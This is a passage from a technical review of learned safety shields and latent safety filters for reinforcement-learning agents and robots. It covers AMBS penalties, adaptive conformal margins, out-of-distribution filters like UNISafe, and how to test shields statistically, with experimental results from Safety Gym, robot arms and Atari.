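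In other tasks, robustness did improve safety. With Hoeffding intervals, the robust shield had the lowest final risk in the antlion task (2.8%) and prevented all crashes in the gravity task. But the agent's reward in the gravity task was −2.56. Each step carries a small penalty and the agent can leave early through an exit, so it probably learned to leave without visiting many checkpoints.

A shield based on point estimates can trap an agent too. The antlion agent with such a shield hardly ever left the area around its starting position. The estimates started from imaginary observations of the possible transitions, which may have made slips towards the predator seem more frequent than they were.

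Unshielded exploration helped in the antlion and gravity tasks, where agents that explored only permitted actions tended to settle on the first acceptable route and miss better ones. In some other tasks, unshielded exploration made no significant difference because the first route was already good enough. Even with unshielded exploration, the adaptive agents in the antlion task kept to a few narrow paths, while the unshielded agent and the agent with the true probabilities explored more freely around their paths.

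Brorholt and colleagues propose starting with an optimistic shield and gradually raising the required level of safety. This would resemble the schedule of He and colleagues, except that even the optimistic shield could block actions when there is strong evidence against them. They have not yet tested this proposal.

### How often to update and how far to look ahead

Computing a new model and shield is the most expensive part of the loop, which is a reason to do it rarely. The researchers varied the number of episodes between updates. Each cell gives the final reward and the chance of an unsafe episode:

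| Task | Every 250 episodes | Every 500 | Every 1,000 | Every 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 14.94 / 12.9% | 14.99 / 10.5% | 14.89 / 8.3% | 14.72 / 7.0% |
| Antlion | −10.74 / 9.7% | −10.46 / 11.0% | 5.27 / 4.5% | 6.06 / 4.0% |
| Sinkholes | 78.71 / 5.4% | 84.78 / 4.1% | 57.05 / 3.6% | 57.93 / 3.6% |
| Gravity | −2.32 / 0.0% | 2.95 / 1.9% | 8.27 / 3.9% | 12.92 / 8.2% |

No single interval between shield updates is best for every task. Frequent updates made the final policy riskier in the aircraft task, and both riskier and much less rewarding in the antlion task. This fits the explanation above, because when the first update comes after only 250 episodes, the first shield based on data has little data behind it and may restrict the agent to a poor route. In the gravity task, frequent updates produced a policy that never crashed but earned almost no reward. The interval did not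 affect the crossroads results.

In these tests, a longer interval both delays the first update and makes later updates less frequent. A designer could separate these two changes by waiting longer before the first update and updating often after that.

The look-ahead had a much clearer effect in two of the tasks:

| Steps ahead | Crossroads | Gravity |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 9.57 / 40.1% | 24.61 / 47.1% |
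| 25 | 9.57 / 40.1% | 22.16 / 21.5% |
| 50 | 9.57 / 40.1% | 19.36 / 13.2% |
| 75 | 9.57 / 40.1% | 13.55 / 6.9% |
| 100 | 5.12 / 0.0% | 8.27 / 4.0% |
| 200 | 5.12 / 0.0% | 1.24 / 1.5% |

In the gravity task, a longer look-ahead steadily reduced both risk and reward, because the same 5% limit had to cover more steps.

The crossroads task has a sharp boundary instead. With a horizon of up to 75 steps, the agent behaved just like an unshielded one, but from 100 steps it always took the safe road. Most of the danger seems to lie near the end of the dangerous road, beyond the shorter horizons. If the 40.1% risk over 100 steps were spread evenly, it would be about 0.5% per step, and a 75-step look-ahead would find a risk of about 32%, far above the limit. The agent chooses its road only once, at the start, so a shield that detects the danger later can't help.

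In the aircraft task, horizons of 25 steps or more gave the same result, because an episode ends after 20 steps. In the antlion and sinkholes tasks, the final risk changed little with the horizon. The right horizon is therefore hard to choose before the agent has learned anything about the environment.

### When the task policy and the shield work against each other

Even an accurate shield can prevent the agent from learning its task. In the conflict mentioned earlier, the task policy keeps steering towards a hazard and the backup policy keeps braking, so the robot doesn't get around the hazard.

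When Goodall and Belardinelli applied the original version of AMBS to Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks, rewards varied widely. They suggest that this conflict was the reason, but they did not test that explanation separately. The problem had not arisen in the same way in their Atari work, where they implicitly assumed that the policy with the highest reward would also be safe. In Safety Gym, the fastest route is often unsafe.

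More training does not solve the problem, because AMBS trains its task policy on rollouts without a shield. In those rollouts, the robot drives straight across the hazard and collects the reward on the other side. The policy cannot learn from them that the shield will stop the robot in the real environment.

### Three ways to penalise danger

Goodall and Belardinelli therefore add safety to the task policy's own training. They modify the policy gradient, the calculation that adjusts the policy after each batch of rollouts. The usual version makes actions more likely the more reward *G* follows them. The three modified versions replace *G* as follows:

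| Method | What replaces *G* |
|---|---|
| Penalty critic | *G* − α*G*ᶜ |
| Probabilistic logic policy gradient (PLPG) | *r* × *G* − α*G*ᶜ |
| Counter-example guided policy optimisation (COPT) | (1 − *W*) × *G* − α*G*ᶜ |

Here *G*ᶜ is the safety cost that follows the action if the agent keeps to its task policy. The weight α is 0.8 for PLPG and 1 for the other two.

The penalty critic subtracts the cost from the reward, so a large enough reward can outweigh a violation. For example, if a route across a hazard brings a reward of 12 and a cost of 10, the difference is 2, and training may favour that route over one that earns nothing.

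PLPG also scales down the reward of actions that make it harder to stay safe. The factor *r* compares two probabilities, both of which assume that the backup policy controls the agent afterwards:

*r* = Pr(safe after taking this action) / Pr(safe if the backup policy chooses this action too)

If the proposed action would lower the backup policy's probability of staying safe from 90% to 9%, then *r* is 0.1, and only a tenth of the reward counts. An action that leaves the probability at 90% keeps its full reward. AMBS estimates *r* from the predicted costs of the backup policy, so the estimate is unreliable until that policy and its critic have learned something useful.

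COPT takes its name from the counter-examples of model checking, which are paths that break the required property. It looks for rollouts with a violation and reduces the reward they contribute. The weight *W* rises smoothly from 0 towards 1 as the cost *x* of a rollout grows:

*W* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*x* − γ^(*n* − 1) × *C*) / κ))

The midpoint, γ^(*n* − 1) × *C*, is the cost of a single violation at the end of an *n*-step rollout. The constant κ sets how gradual the change is.

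Goodall and Belardinelli intend this to scale the reward of unsafe rollouts to zero. In the example, the route across the hazard would then count as −10 instead of 2. However, they list κ as 10, the same as the cost *C* of a violation. Taken literally, this makes the formula so gradual that it multiplies the reward of a safe rollout by about 0.7 and that of a rollout with one violation by about 0.5. The route would then count as 6 − 10 = −4, so training would still discourage it.

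All three methods rely on predicted costs, so an inaccurate model can steer the policy away from safe actions. But AMBS recalculates these costs from its current model in every round of training, so early false alarms lose their influence as the model improves. Latent shielding instead stores its punishments with the agent's experience, where they remain even if the shield intervened unnecessarily.

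### Results in Safety Gym

In the three Safety Gym tasks, a robot receives 64-by-64-pixel images and must drive to one goal after another while avoiding marked hazards. The robot is a simple vehicle called Point in two tasks and a two-wheeled car in the third. PointGoal2 has more obstacles than PointGoal1 and adds vases that the robot must not hit.

The researchers compared the three versions of AMBS with an unshielded Dreamer agent that uses an augmented Lagrangian. The Lagrangian method also subtracts a cost from the reward, but it adjusts the cost's weight automatically, raising it while the expected cost is above a limit and lowering it otherwise. Each cell in the table shows the final reward and the total number of violations during training, averaged over five runs.

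| Task | Penalty critic | PLPG | COPT | Lagrangian, no shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1, 1 million frames | 17.3 / 9,354 | 17.8 / 13,937 | 18.2 / 10,766 | 19.2 / 24,996 |
| PointGoal2, 1.5 million frames | 10.6 / 29,720 | 10.3 / 30,673 | 9.2 / 30,839 | 15.8 / 52,157 |
| CarGoal1, 1 million frames | 8.9 / 11,423 | 5.9 / 13,236 | 6.0 / 14,500 | 11.2 / 28,639 |

AMBS reduced violations by 41% to 63%, depending on the task and the penalty. With only five runs the averages are uncertain, but its 95% confidence intervals for violations do not overlap with the Lagrangian agent's in any task. The three penalties are harder to tell apart. On PointGoal1, for example, the intervals for the penalty critic (9,354 ± 3,734) and PLPG (13,937 ± 1,722) overlap.

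The shielded agents learned more slowly. On PointGoal1 they nearly caught up with the Lagrangian agent, but on PointGoal2 they earned at least about a third less, and their rewards were still rising when training ended. They were also far from safe, since even the best result on PointGoal1 amounts to about nine violations per 1,000 frames, the usual length of an episode.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from the shield. The Lagrangian agent's penalty starts with a weight of 0.01 and has to grow during training, while the AMBS penalties have their full weight from the beginning. An unshielded agent with the same fixed penalty would have made a fairer comparison, but the experiments do not include one.

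Goodall and Belardinelli also continued training on PointGoal1 for 10 million frames. The AMBS agents accumulated about 17,000 to 19,000 violations, and the Lagrangian agent about 46,000. Each method's total was at most about twice its total in the 1-million-frame runs, so violations became much rarer as training went on.

In the longer runs, the policy trained with the simple penalty critic appeared to diverge, becoming unstable instead of settling down, and its final reward was 16.6. PLPG and COPT stayed more stable and reached 19.5 and 18.7, close to the Lagrangian agent's 19.7. The confidence intervals overlap, so these five runs are only weak evidence that the more elaborate penalties lead to higher final reward. Goodall and Belardinelli do not prove that either PLPG or COPT converges.

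## When the dynamics change or the observations hide a danger

A shield trained in one setting can fail in ways that more data from that setting won't correct. A robot carrying a heavy load brakes more slowly than its model predicts, however accurate the model is for the unloaded robot. And if a cooking robot has only an ordinary camera, more recordings from it won't show how hot a pan is.

### Inferring the current dynamics

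A learning agent can adapt to a change in dynamics by estimating them again while the robot is moving. Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025) do this in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* for robots whose mass, friction and other physical properties differ from one episode to the next. Because the agent cannot observe these hidden parameters, it estimates the dynamics from how the robot responds to its actions.

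Their method uses a function encoder, a set of neural networks *g*₁, …, *g*ₖ whose weighted sum predicts the next state:

*ŝ′* = *b*₁*g*₁(*s*, *a*) + … + *b*ₖ*g*ₖ(*s*, *a*)

The networks, called basis functions, learn in advance from many versions of the robot and then stay fixed. During an episode, the program changes only the weights *b*. It fits them to the recent transitions by least squares, which is fast enough to repeat as new transitions arrive.

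In a simplified example, the model predicts the change in the robot's speed from two basis functions, the motor's push and the robot's present speed. Starting from rest, a push of 1 raises the speed by 0.5, so the first weight is *b*₁ = 0.5. With the motor off, a robot moving at speed 1 slows by 0.1, so the second is *b*₂ = −0.1. A braking push of −1.8 at speed 1 should change the speed by −0.9 − 0.1 = −1, which stops the robot in one step. If a load doubles the robot's mass, both responses halve. After the loaded robot repeats the first two transitions, the weights become 0.25 and −0.05, and the model predicts that the same braking push will leave the robot moving at speed 0.5.

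The policy also receives the weights as an input, so it can learn to drive a heavy robot differently from a light one.

### Turning past errors into a margin

The predictions will still be somewhat wrong, so the shield needs a safety margin. Conformal prediction sets one from the errors the model has made so far. Suppose the model has made *t* predictions and the designer accepts a probability δ that the next error will exceed the margin. The method sorts the past errors from smallest to largest and uses the one at position

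⌈(*t* + 1)(1 − δ)⌉

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. With 100 past errors and δ = 2%, the position is 99, so the margin is the second-largest error. With fewer than 49 past errors, no finite margin can meet the 2% target.

The guarantee requires the errors to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The next error is then equally likely to take any of the 101 places in the ranking, so it has at least a 99 in 101 chance of falling within the margin. The method assumes nothing about the shape of the error distribution or the quality of the model, although a poor model gets a wide margin.

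This assumption fails for a moving robot, because each state depends on the one before. If the robot moves from a smooth floor to a rough one, its later errors will be larger than its earlier ones. Kwon and colleagues therefore use adaptive conformal prediction, which adjusts the working value of δ after each step. Suppose the target is 2% and the step size λ is 0.01. An error outside the margin lowers the working value from 2% to 1.02%, which widens the margin. Each error inside the margin raises it by 0.02 percentage points, so it takes 49 such errors to undo one miss.

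This rule has a guarantee that holds however the errors arise. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, give it in the following form: over *T* steps, the share of misses differs from the target α by at most

(max(α, 1 − α) + λ) / (*T*λ)

With the values above, this is 9.9 percentage points over 1,000 steps and about 1 point over 10,000, so the guarantee is loose over a single episode. It also limits only how often the margin fails, so the failures could all occur beside an obstacle.

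### Filtering the actions

Kwon and colleagues' shield works as follows:

1. If the robot is far enough from every obstacle, the policy acts freely.
2. Otherwise, the shield samples several candidate actions from the policy and predicts the next state for each.
3. It scores each action by its predicted clearance, minus twice the conformal margin Γ. The margin counts twice because the predicted positions of the robot and the obstacle can both be wrong.
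4. It picks at random from the highest-scoring actions with a positive score. If no score is positive, it takes the action with the highest score.

Suppose the robot must stay more than 20 cm from an obstacle:

| Action | Predicted distance | Score if Γ = 3 cm | Score if Γ = 6 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on | 24 cm | −2 | −8 |
| Slight left | 30 cm | 4 | −2 |
| Hard left | 35 cm | 9 | 3 |

With a margin of 3 cm, both a slight turn and a sharp turn pass the shield's check. If the robot's predictions get worse and the margin grows to 6 cm, only the sharp turn passes. With a margin of 8 cm, no action passes, and the shield turns the robot hard left without any assurance that this is safe.

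Kwon and colleagues prove that the long-run share of steps with a violation is at most δ + ε̄(1 − δ), where ε̄ is the share of steps at which no action passes. With δ = 2% and ε̄ = 10%, the bound is 11.8%. The theorem assumes that the margin holds with probability 1 − δ at every step, which is more than the adaptive rule guarantees. It also does not show that ε̄ is small. The shield usually checks only one or two steps ahead, so a heavy robot may reach a state where it can no longer brake in time.

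The start of an episode is another weak point. During the first 100 steps, the shield only collects errors and applies no conformal margin. The function encoder also has the fewest transitions to infer the new dynamics from during this period.

### Experiments with unfamiliar parameters

The researchers tested the method on two simulated robots with four tasks each, training three agents per task. During training, they drew gravity, damping, mass, inertia and friction from the range 0.3 to 1.7. For the out-of-distribution tests, they used values from 0.15 to 0.3 and from 1.7 to 2.5, and added obstacles. They combined the shield with a training penalty that discourages actions with a high expected safety cost.

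In these tests, the combined method consistently came close to the best trade-off between reward and violations, even though it had to infer the true parameters and the six competing algorithms were given them. Some of the competitors had similarly few violations but earned less reward. The shield ran its full check on 7% to 29% of steps, and the whole method made episodes take 5% to 45% longer to run.

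The results were less favourable in a separate comparison of settings. With ten candidate actions per step, the combined method had fewer violations than its base learning algorithm in four of the eight robot–task pairs and more in the other four. Sampling more candidates did not help consistently. Kwon and colleagues attribute this to prediction errors, which can give an unsafe action a high score. Without the shield, the base algorithm had violations on only 0.6% to 2.5% of steps, so even a guaranteed limit of 2% would have been no improvement in five of the eight pairs.

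The method also needs an offline dataset. The function encoder learned from 1,000 episodes of 1,000 steps each, collected by an already trained policy. A physical robot taking one step per second would need more than 11 days to collect this much data, and somebody would have to keep changing its load and the floor. Any accidents during collection happen before the shield exists. If the data omit extreme conditions, the basis functions may be unable to represent them, and Kwon and colleagues warn that users may then trust the shield too much.

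### Familiar appearance, unfamiliar behaviour

The function encoder works with measured positions and speeds, but a robot that relies on cameras can use a world model instead. The latent safety filter of Nakamura and colleagues, described earlier, uses such a model to compute the states from which the robot can still avoid failure. Control engineers call this reachability analysis and normally do it with known equations of motion. With a learned model, the result can be no more accurate than the model's predictions.

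The filter that stopped a robot arm from spilling sweets was trained only on red bags of Skittles on a wooden table. Nakamura and colleagues tested it by replaying a lift known to cause a spill, using green and purple Skittles bags and a red bag on a black cloth. The filter prevented the spill each time. It failed with bags of classic and peanut M&M's, which are stiffer. With the classic bag, it intervened before the spill but too late to prevent it. The researchers suggest that the vision network recognised the bags as similar, while the part of the model that predicts motion had learned only how a Skittles bag moves.

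A world model can also miss a danger absent from its training data by predicting a familiar outcome instead. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives the example of a simulated car whose training data never included entering a certain forbidden area. When the model simulated the car driving into that area, the predicted images showed it jumping to a safe place elsewhere. A filter that checked only the predicted states would not have detected the danger.

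Their filter, UNISafe, therefore treats unfamiliar predictions as failures. A small ensemble of networks predicts the next latent state, and the filter measures how much the networks disagree. The measure separates disagreement caused by missing data from randomness that every network predicts. If the disagreement *u* exceeds a threshold ε, the safety margin becomes negative even if the predicted state looks safe:

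margin = min( ℓ(*z*), κ(ε − *u*) )

Here ℓ(*z*) is the failure classifier's ordinary margin, and κ is a positive constant. The reachability calculation uses the combined margin, so the backup policy learns to avoid states that lead to known failures and states from which the robot would inevitably enter unfamiliar situations.

The researchers set the threshold by conformal prediction. For the block-stacking game Jenga, they held back 30 recorded runs and found, for each, the level of disagreement that 10% of its steps exceeded. The threshold was the 28th smallest of these 30 levels. There should then be a 90% chance that at least 90% of the steps in a new run of the same kind fall below the threshold. This limits false alarms in familiar conditions, but it does not guarantee that the filter will detect an unfamiliar danger.

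UNISafe, a latent safety filter with an uncertainty check, was tested on a real robot arm by replaying 50 recorded action sequences that had knocked over a Jenga tower. The failure rate was 8% with UNISafe and 82% with a latent safety filter that lacked the check. The training data contained only 90 failures, far fewer than the ways a tower can fall. In a simulated car task, UNISafe's advantage disappeared once the training data included enough dangerous driving. With no dangerous examples, UNISafe's average accuracy across safe and unsafe states was 84%, while the ordinary filter's was 50%, no better than guessing. With 1,000 random drives added, both reached 97%.

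### Using the prediction error itself

Cao and Bansal show that all the networks in an ensemble can agree and be wrong. They trained a world model on 1,500 drives of a simulated car, none on slippery ground, then added a slippery region where the car moved 1.5 times as fast. The images and actions there resembled those in training, so the ensemble's disagreement stayed low, and the car hit an obstacle while using UNISafe.

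Cao and Bansal's own filter compares each predicted latent state with the one the encoder infers from the next image. It uses adaptive conformal prediction to turn recent differences into a radius, then uses the lowest safety value it can find within that radius of the next predicted state. When the car started to slip, the radius grew, and the filter steered away in time. They report that the method also reduced failures in hardware experiments.

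The filter caps the radius because a wide search would include latent states that don't correspond to anything real. The cap comes from earlier runs, and the guarantee for the capped version again assumes that the new run is exchangeable with them. A slippery patch that was absent from those runs violates this assumption, so the guarantee does not cover the change that the experiment tests. The filter also can't widen the radius until it observes a wrong prediction. Widening helps if the car slips for several steps before it reaches an obstacle, but not if the first slip sends it over a ledge.

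### Dangers the sensors do not show

Comparing predictions with observations cannot reveal a danger that is missing from both. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a robot arm that holds a pan of wax on a hotplate and must lift it before the wax exceeds 72 °C. The researchers trained one latent safety filter with a colour camera and another with both colour and infrared cameras. Over 20 trials, the filter with infrared always lifted the pan in time, while the colour-only filter failed 85% of the time.

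Wax changes in appearance as it melts, but the change reveals little about its temperature. Kim and colleagues used mutual information to measure how much of the uncertainty about overheating each camera removes. The colour image removed 22% and the infrared image 80%. Accuracy differed much less, at 87% for colour and 97% for infrared, because most moments are safe and a classifier can score well by recognising only those.

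The colour-only model was also poor at predicting how the robot's actions affect the danger. In one recording the arm lifted the pan, and the model still predicted overheating. A backup policy trained in such a model is unlikely to learn that lifting the pan helps.

A second task involved an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. Camera images showed when a spill had happened but could not be used to predict one. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the camera-only model put the probability of a spill below 20% for more than half of the action sequences that caused one. When the model also used a touch sensor on the gripper, it made this mistake for only one sequence.

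More camera recordings would not solve this, because a model that cannot distinguish full bottles from empty ones learns only their average risk, as with the wet and dry floors in the earlier example.

The most direct remedy is to add a sensor. If the deployed robot can't carry one, Kim and colleagues use the extra sensor only during training, so that the world model learns to represent temperature and estimate it from colour images. For the bottle, where the images contain too little information, they instead adjust the filter's caution according to how well the model predicts failures. Both methods made the robot safer when it had only a colour camera, but also more conservative.

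A danger can also be visible in the image but missing from the latent state. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) studies an obstacle that appears only in the camera image and that the encoder may discard. A separate latent state trained for safety kept the obstacle. When all filters were set to miss the same share of hazards, the filter using this state generally blocked about half as many safe actions as filters using the planner's latent state or a jointly trained one. This suggests that adding a safety objective to a shared model, as latent shielding and AMBS do, may not always preserve the relevant details.

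### The cost of caution

Any filter that distrusts the unfamiliar will sometimes prevent the robot from doing its job. Seo and colleagues measured this in a simulation where an arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three, starting from 1,000 different positions:

| Filter | Safe success | Failure | Task unfinished | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
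| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe, without separating out randomness | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

UNISafe prevented many failures and completed the most tasks safely, although it replaced more than a third of the actions. The version in the last row, which also treated ordinary randomness as a lack of knowledge, had slightly fewer failures, but the arm safely completed fewer tasks than with no filter.

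The filter's accuracy also depends on its threshold. In a simulated car task with no failures in the training data, the calibrated filter recognised 95% of unsafe states and accepted 93% of safe ones. Raising the threshold by 0.3 reduced the share of unsafe states it recognised to 43%, and lowering it by 0.3 reduced the share of safe states it accepted to 85%.

How a shield chooses the replacement action also affects whether the agent can finish its task. Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025), in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, study this with Dyna-Q, which extends Q-learning by training on simulated experience from a learned model. If the agent's policy could take an unsafe action within the next few steps, their shield simulates the agent and the shield together and updates a temporary copy of the reward table. The agent then uses this copy to choose its action.

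In one test, new obstacles blocked the route the agent had learned. A shield that replaced every unsafe action with "stop" prevented collisions but left the agent stuck. With a prediction horizon of one step, the new shield guided the agent around the obstacles on a path that was on average 6% longer than the best route. A horizon of two steps reduced the excess to 5% but increased the computing time per step by about half. In another test, a gate on the learned route stayed closed until the third time step. The stopping shield did best in this test because waiting at the gate happened to be the fastest choice.

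Jin and colleagues present these changes as a stand-in for the gap between simulation and reality, but their shield does not learn what is safe. They assume a fallback controller, an up-to-date list of safe states and a separate safety model that contains every possible transition. The learned model only helps the agent choose among actions already known to be safe. The tests therefore show that an agent can find a new route without retraining, in grids of at most 49 squares, but not that the shield would keep a real robot safe if it slid in a way the safety model ruled out.

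Even a correct safety model can leave the agent with few permitted actions. Jin and colleagues consider an obstacle that can move one square per step in any of four directions. After three steps it could be in any of 25 squares, more than half of their largest grid. A shield that must rule out every possible collision would have to keep the agent out of all 25, although the obstacle will occupy only one.

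When even the backup action leads somewhere unfamiliar, Seo and colleagues propose that the robot stop and ask for human help. In their Jenga setup, the arm kept working when the target block had a new colour, but stopped when the scene looked very different from the training data. Stopping is a reasonable last resort for an arm beside a tower of blocks, but it may put a car on a motorway or a robot halfway through a step in more danger. *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) applies a latent safety filter to a real Unitree G1 humanoid. The filter sends its commands through the robot's own walking controller, so it can change where the robot walks while the controller moves the legs.

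## Testing a learned shield

In many test environments, an agent can avoid every violation by standing still. Huang, Ji and colleagues (2023) point out in *SafeDreamer* that this works in the Safety-Gymnasium robot tasks, where each episode begins in a safe place. A low number of violations therefore isn't enough to show that a shield works. A test also has to measure how much task performance the agent gave up and whether the shield caused the improvement.

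### What to measure

The test needs at least three agents with the same learning algorithm, the same number of training steps and several random seeds each. One has no shield and one has the learned shield. The third has the same model and safety labels, but its shield never overrides an action. This agent is a useful control because learning to predict violations can change an agent's behaviour even without interventions. For each agent, the tester should do the following:

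1. Count violations during training, because protecting the agent while it learns is a main purpose of the shield.
2. Count violations in the earliest phase separately. A learned shield is weakest then, and a total over a long run can conceal this.
3. Count violations after training, with learning and random exploration switched off, once with the shield and once without. The second count shows whether the policy has become safe or still depends on the shield.
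4. Record how often the shield intervenes and how many interventions were unnecessary.
5. Compare the average reward with that of the unshielded agent.
6. Compare the results with those of a shield that uses the true model, if one is available. This separates the effects of a wrong model from the cost of shielding itself.
7. Time each decision, including the slowest. A car that acts ten times per second has a tenth of a second for each check.

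Including violations from before the shield starts can change a test's conclusion. *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments via Adaptive Shielding* (Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2024) presents a shield called ADVICE that starts only after 1,000 unshielded episodes. Its main graphs cover episodes 1,000 to 2,000, with all counters reset to zero, and the complete curves are in an appendix. Suppose an unshielded agent crashes 300 times in its first 1,000 episodes and 100 times in the next 1,000, and a shield halves the second number. A graph that starts at episode 1,000 shows 50% fewer crashes, but the reduction over the whole run is 12.5%. In the paper's experiments, ADVICE still ended with fewer violations than a Lagrangian agent that had penalised them from the first episode.

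Counting a shield's interventions can explain why it fails to reduce crashes. Bethell and colleagues also tested a shield that stores every action that ended in a crash and blocks close matches. Its agent crashed about as often as an unshielded one because the shield never activated in any task. The robot's observations consisted of about 32 numbers, and it never came close enough to a stored case to trigger the shield.

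The amount of reward lost to shielding can depend on the details of the task. With ADVICE, the robot took a longer route around obstacles and earned less reward. When the researchers doubled the maximum episode length to 2,000 steps, it earned very similar reward to the other agents, so the time limit explained much of the loss.

In Brorholt and colleagues' gravity task, knowing the true probabilities would have recovered about half of the reward lost by using the learned shield. But an accurate model doesn't make up for a short horizon. Huang and colleagues' planner used the real simulator and still struggled to avoid moving obstacles, because it looked only a limited distance ahead and had no critic to estimate later costs. A reference shield that uses the true model should therefore have the same horizon and backup policy as the learned one.

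### How many clean episodes are enough

If an agent has a probability *p* of a violation in each episode, its chance of completing *n* episodes without one is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean test:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

This is the one-sided version of the Clopper–Pearson limit used earlier. For large *n*, it is close to 3/*n*.

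| Episodes, all without a violation | Failure rates ruled out with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | Above 26% |
| 15 | Above 18% |
| 45 | Above 6.4% |
| 300 | Above 1.0% |
| 3,000 | Above 0.1% |

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues used 15 episodes for each evaluation of their robust shield. Fifteen episodes without a failure are convincing evidence for the tasks that required only a 50% chance of safety. They are weak evidence for the task that required 99%, because an agent that fails in 10% of episodes still has a 21% chance of completing all 15 safely. Confirming 99% would take 299 episodes without a failure, or about 470 with one. Pooling the three random seeds gives 45 episodes, but it tests only the average of three policies, one of which may be much worse than the others.

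Comparing two rare failure rates takes even more data. To have an 80% chance of detecting a reduction from 2% to 1%, a tester needs about 2,300 episodes for each agent. Longer episodes only partly make up for having fewer of them, because consecutive steps share the same layout and much of the same danger. In a small simulated environment, testers can avoid running all these episodes by using a model checker to calculate the failure rate from the true probabilities, as Brorholt and colleagues did.

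### Checking the predicted risks

A shield's risk estimates are calibrated if violations follow about 5% of the actions with a predicted risk of 5%, and likewise for every other value. To test this, the tester collects predictions from separate runs, sorts them by predicted risk and divides them into groups of equal size. The share of violations in each group should match its average prediction. Here is an invented example with 1,000 cases per group:

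| Average predicted risk | Observed violations | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.1 points |
| 3% | 8% | 5 points |
| 10% | 12% | 2 points |
| 40% | 39% | 1 point |

The expected calibration error is the average difference, weighted by group size. Here it is about 2 percentage points, but calibration matters most in the groups near the shield's limit. A shield with a 5% limit would permit the actions in the second group, although 8% of them lead to a violation.

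A shield also needs more than good calibration. If 10% of all actions lead to a violation, a model that predicts 10% every time is perfectly calibrated but can't help the shield choose between actions. The Brier score, another common measure, reflects this weakness. It is the average of (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the predicted risk and *y* is 1 if a violation occurred and 0 otherwise. The constant prediction scores 0.09, while a model that always predicted 1 for violations and 0 otherwise would score 0.

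*How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin, 2025) applies these measures to three systems controlled from camera images: a simulated racing car, a simulated pole balanced on a cart, and a small physical racing car. Some of the predictors estimated the chance of safety directly from recent images. Others used a world model to predict future observations, then classified those as safe or unsafe. The world-model predictors did better over long horizons.

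As predictions extend further ahead, the predicted images gradually stop resembling the real images used to train the safety classifier. Mao and colleagues therefore adjust the classifier during use. They make several altered copies of each image and train the classifier to give the same confident answer for all of them. This needs no new labels, and it improved accuracy when the images had drifted. But training the classifier to be confident can also make its probabilities too extreme, so a tester should check calibration again after the adjustment.

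The mix of safe and unsafe cases in the training data also affects the predicted risk. Mao and colleagues trained on equal numbers of each so that the network would not neglect the rarer kind. If only 1% of real cases are unsafe, a network trained this way will tend to exaggerate the risk. Recalibrating it on separate data with the natural mix can correct this. The researchers chose among seven recalibration methods, then used conformal prediction to bound the error in each group. This bound applies to a group's average, so the predicted risk for a single image may still be far off.

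### The outcomes of blocked actions

In these experiments, the controller acted regardless of the predictor's estimate, so the researchers could observe every outcome. When a working shield overrides an action, they cannot observe what that action would have done. Suppose the shield predicts a 20% risk, the backup policy takes over and nothing goes wrong. The prediction may have been right and the intervention useful, or the original action may have been harmless.

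Counting blocked actions as "predicted 20%, observed safe" would make even a perfect shield look overcautious. Leaving them out restricts the test to permitted actions, which under the published AMBS settings have an estimated risk of at most about 1%, so the test could not detect false alarms. Even permitted actions give misleading results if the shield intervenes a few steps later, because AMBS estimates what will happen if the task policy stays in control, while the tester observes the outcome with the shield's help.

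In a simulator, the tester can save the state just before an intervention, switch off the shield and run the task policy from there many times. The share of runs with a violation estimates the true risk, and the intervention was unnecessary if that risk was within the limit. Many runs are needed because even an action with a 20% risk usually causes no violation. For a shield such as RECREG, which assumes that the backup policy will take over after the proposed action, each run must take that action and then follow the backup policy.

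A physical system can't return to a saved state, but if violations are tolerable, the shield can let through a random sample of the actions it would block. Suppose it blocks 4,000 actions with a predicted risk of about 20% and lets 200 more like them go ahead, without intervening again until the horizon has passed. If 4 of the 200 end in a violation, the estimated risk is 2%, with a 95% interval from about 0.5% to 5%. The shield is clearly overcautious, but the test allowed four real violations. It is safer to run the shield without letting it intervene while a person operates the robot, but this tests the predictions only in situations that the person's behaviour produces.

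### The AMBS results on Atari

Goodall and Belardinelli tested AMBS on five Atari games, training each agent once for 10 million steps. They compared it with DreamerV3 without a shield, DreamerV3 with a Lagrangian penalty, and two unshielded agents that have no world model, IQN and Rainbow. Each cell shows the best episode score and the total number of violations during training.

| Game | DreamerV3 | AMBS | Lagrangian | IQN | Rainbow |
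|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Assault* | 14,738 / 18,745 | 44,467 / 12,638 | 19,832 / 16,802 | 9,959 / 24,462 | 9,632 / 24,019 |
| *Double Dunk* | 24 / 877,499 | 24 / 66,248 | 24 / 359,018 | 24 / 188,363 | Did not converge |
| *Enduro* | 2,369 / 167,933 | 2,367 / 132,147 | 2,365 / 174,217 | 2,375 / 129,012 | 2,383 / 108,000 |
| *Kung-Fu Master* | 97,000 / 427,476 | 117,200 / 10,936 | 97,200 / 567,559 | 51,600 / 284,909 | 59,500 / 612,762 |
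| *Seaquest* | 4,860 / 73,641 | 145,550 / 40,147 | 1,940 / 64,679 | 34,150 / 53,516 | 1,900 / 67,101 |

AMBS had fewer violations than the unshielded DreamerV3 agent in all five games. The reduction was 97% in *Kung-Fu Master* and 92% in *Double Dunk*, but only 21% in *Enduro*. If shielding had no effect, AMBS would have fewer violations in all five games about 3% of the time by chance. The results are reasonable evidence that the shield helps, even with a single run per game.

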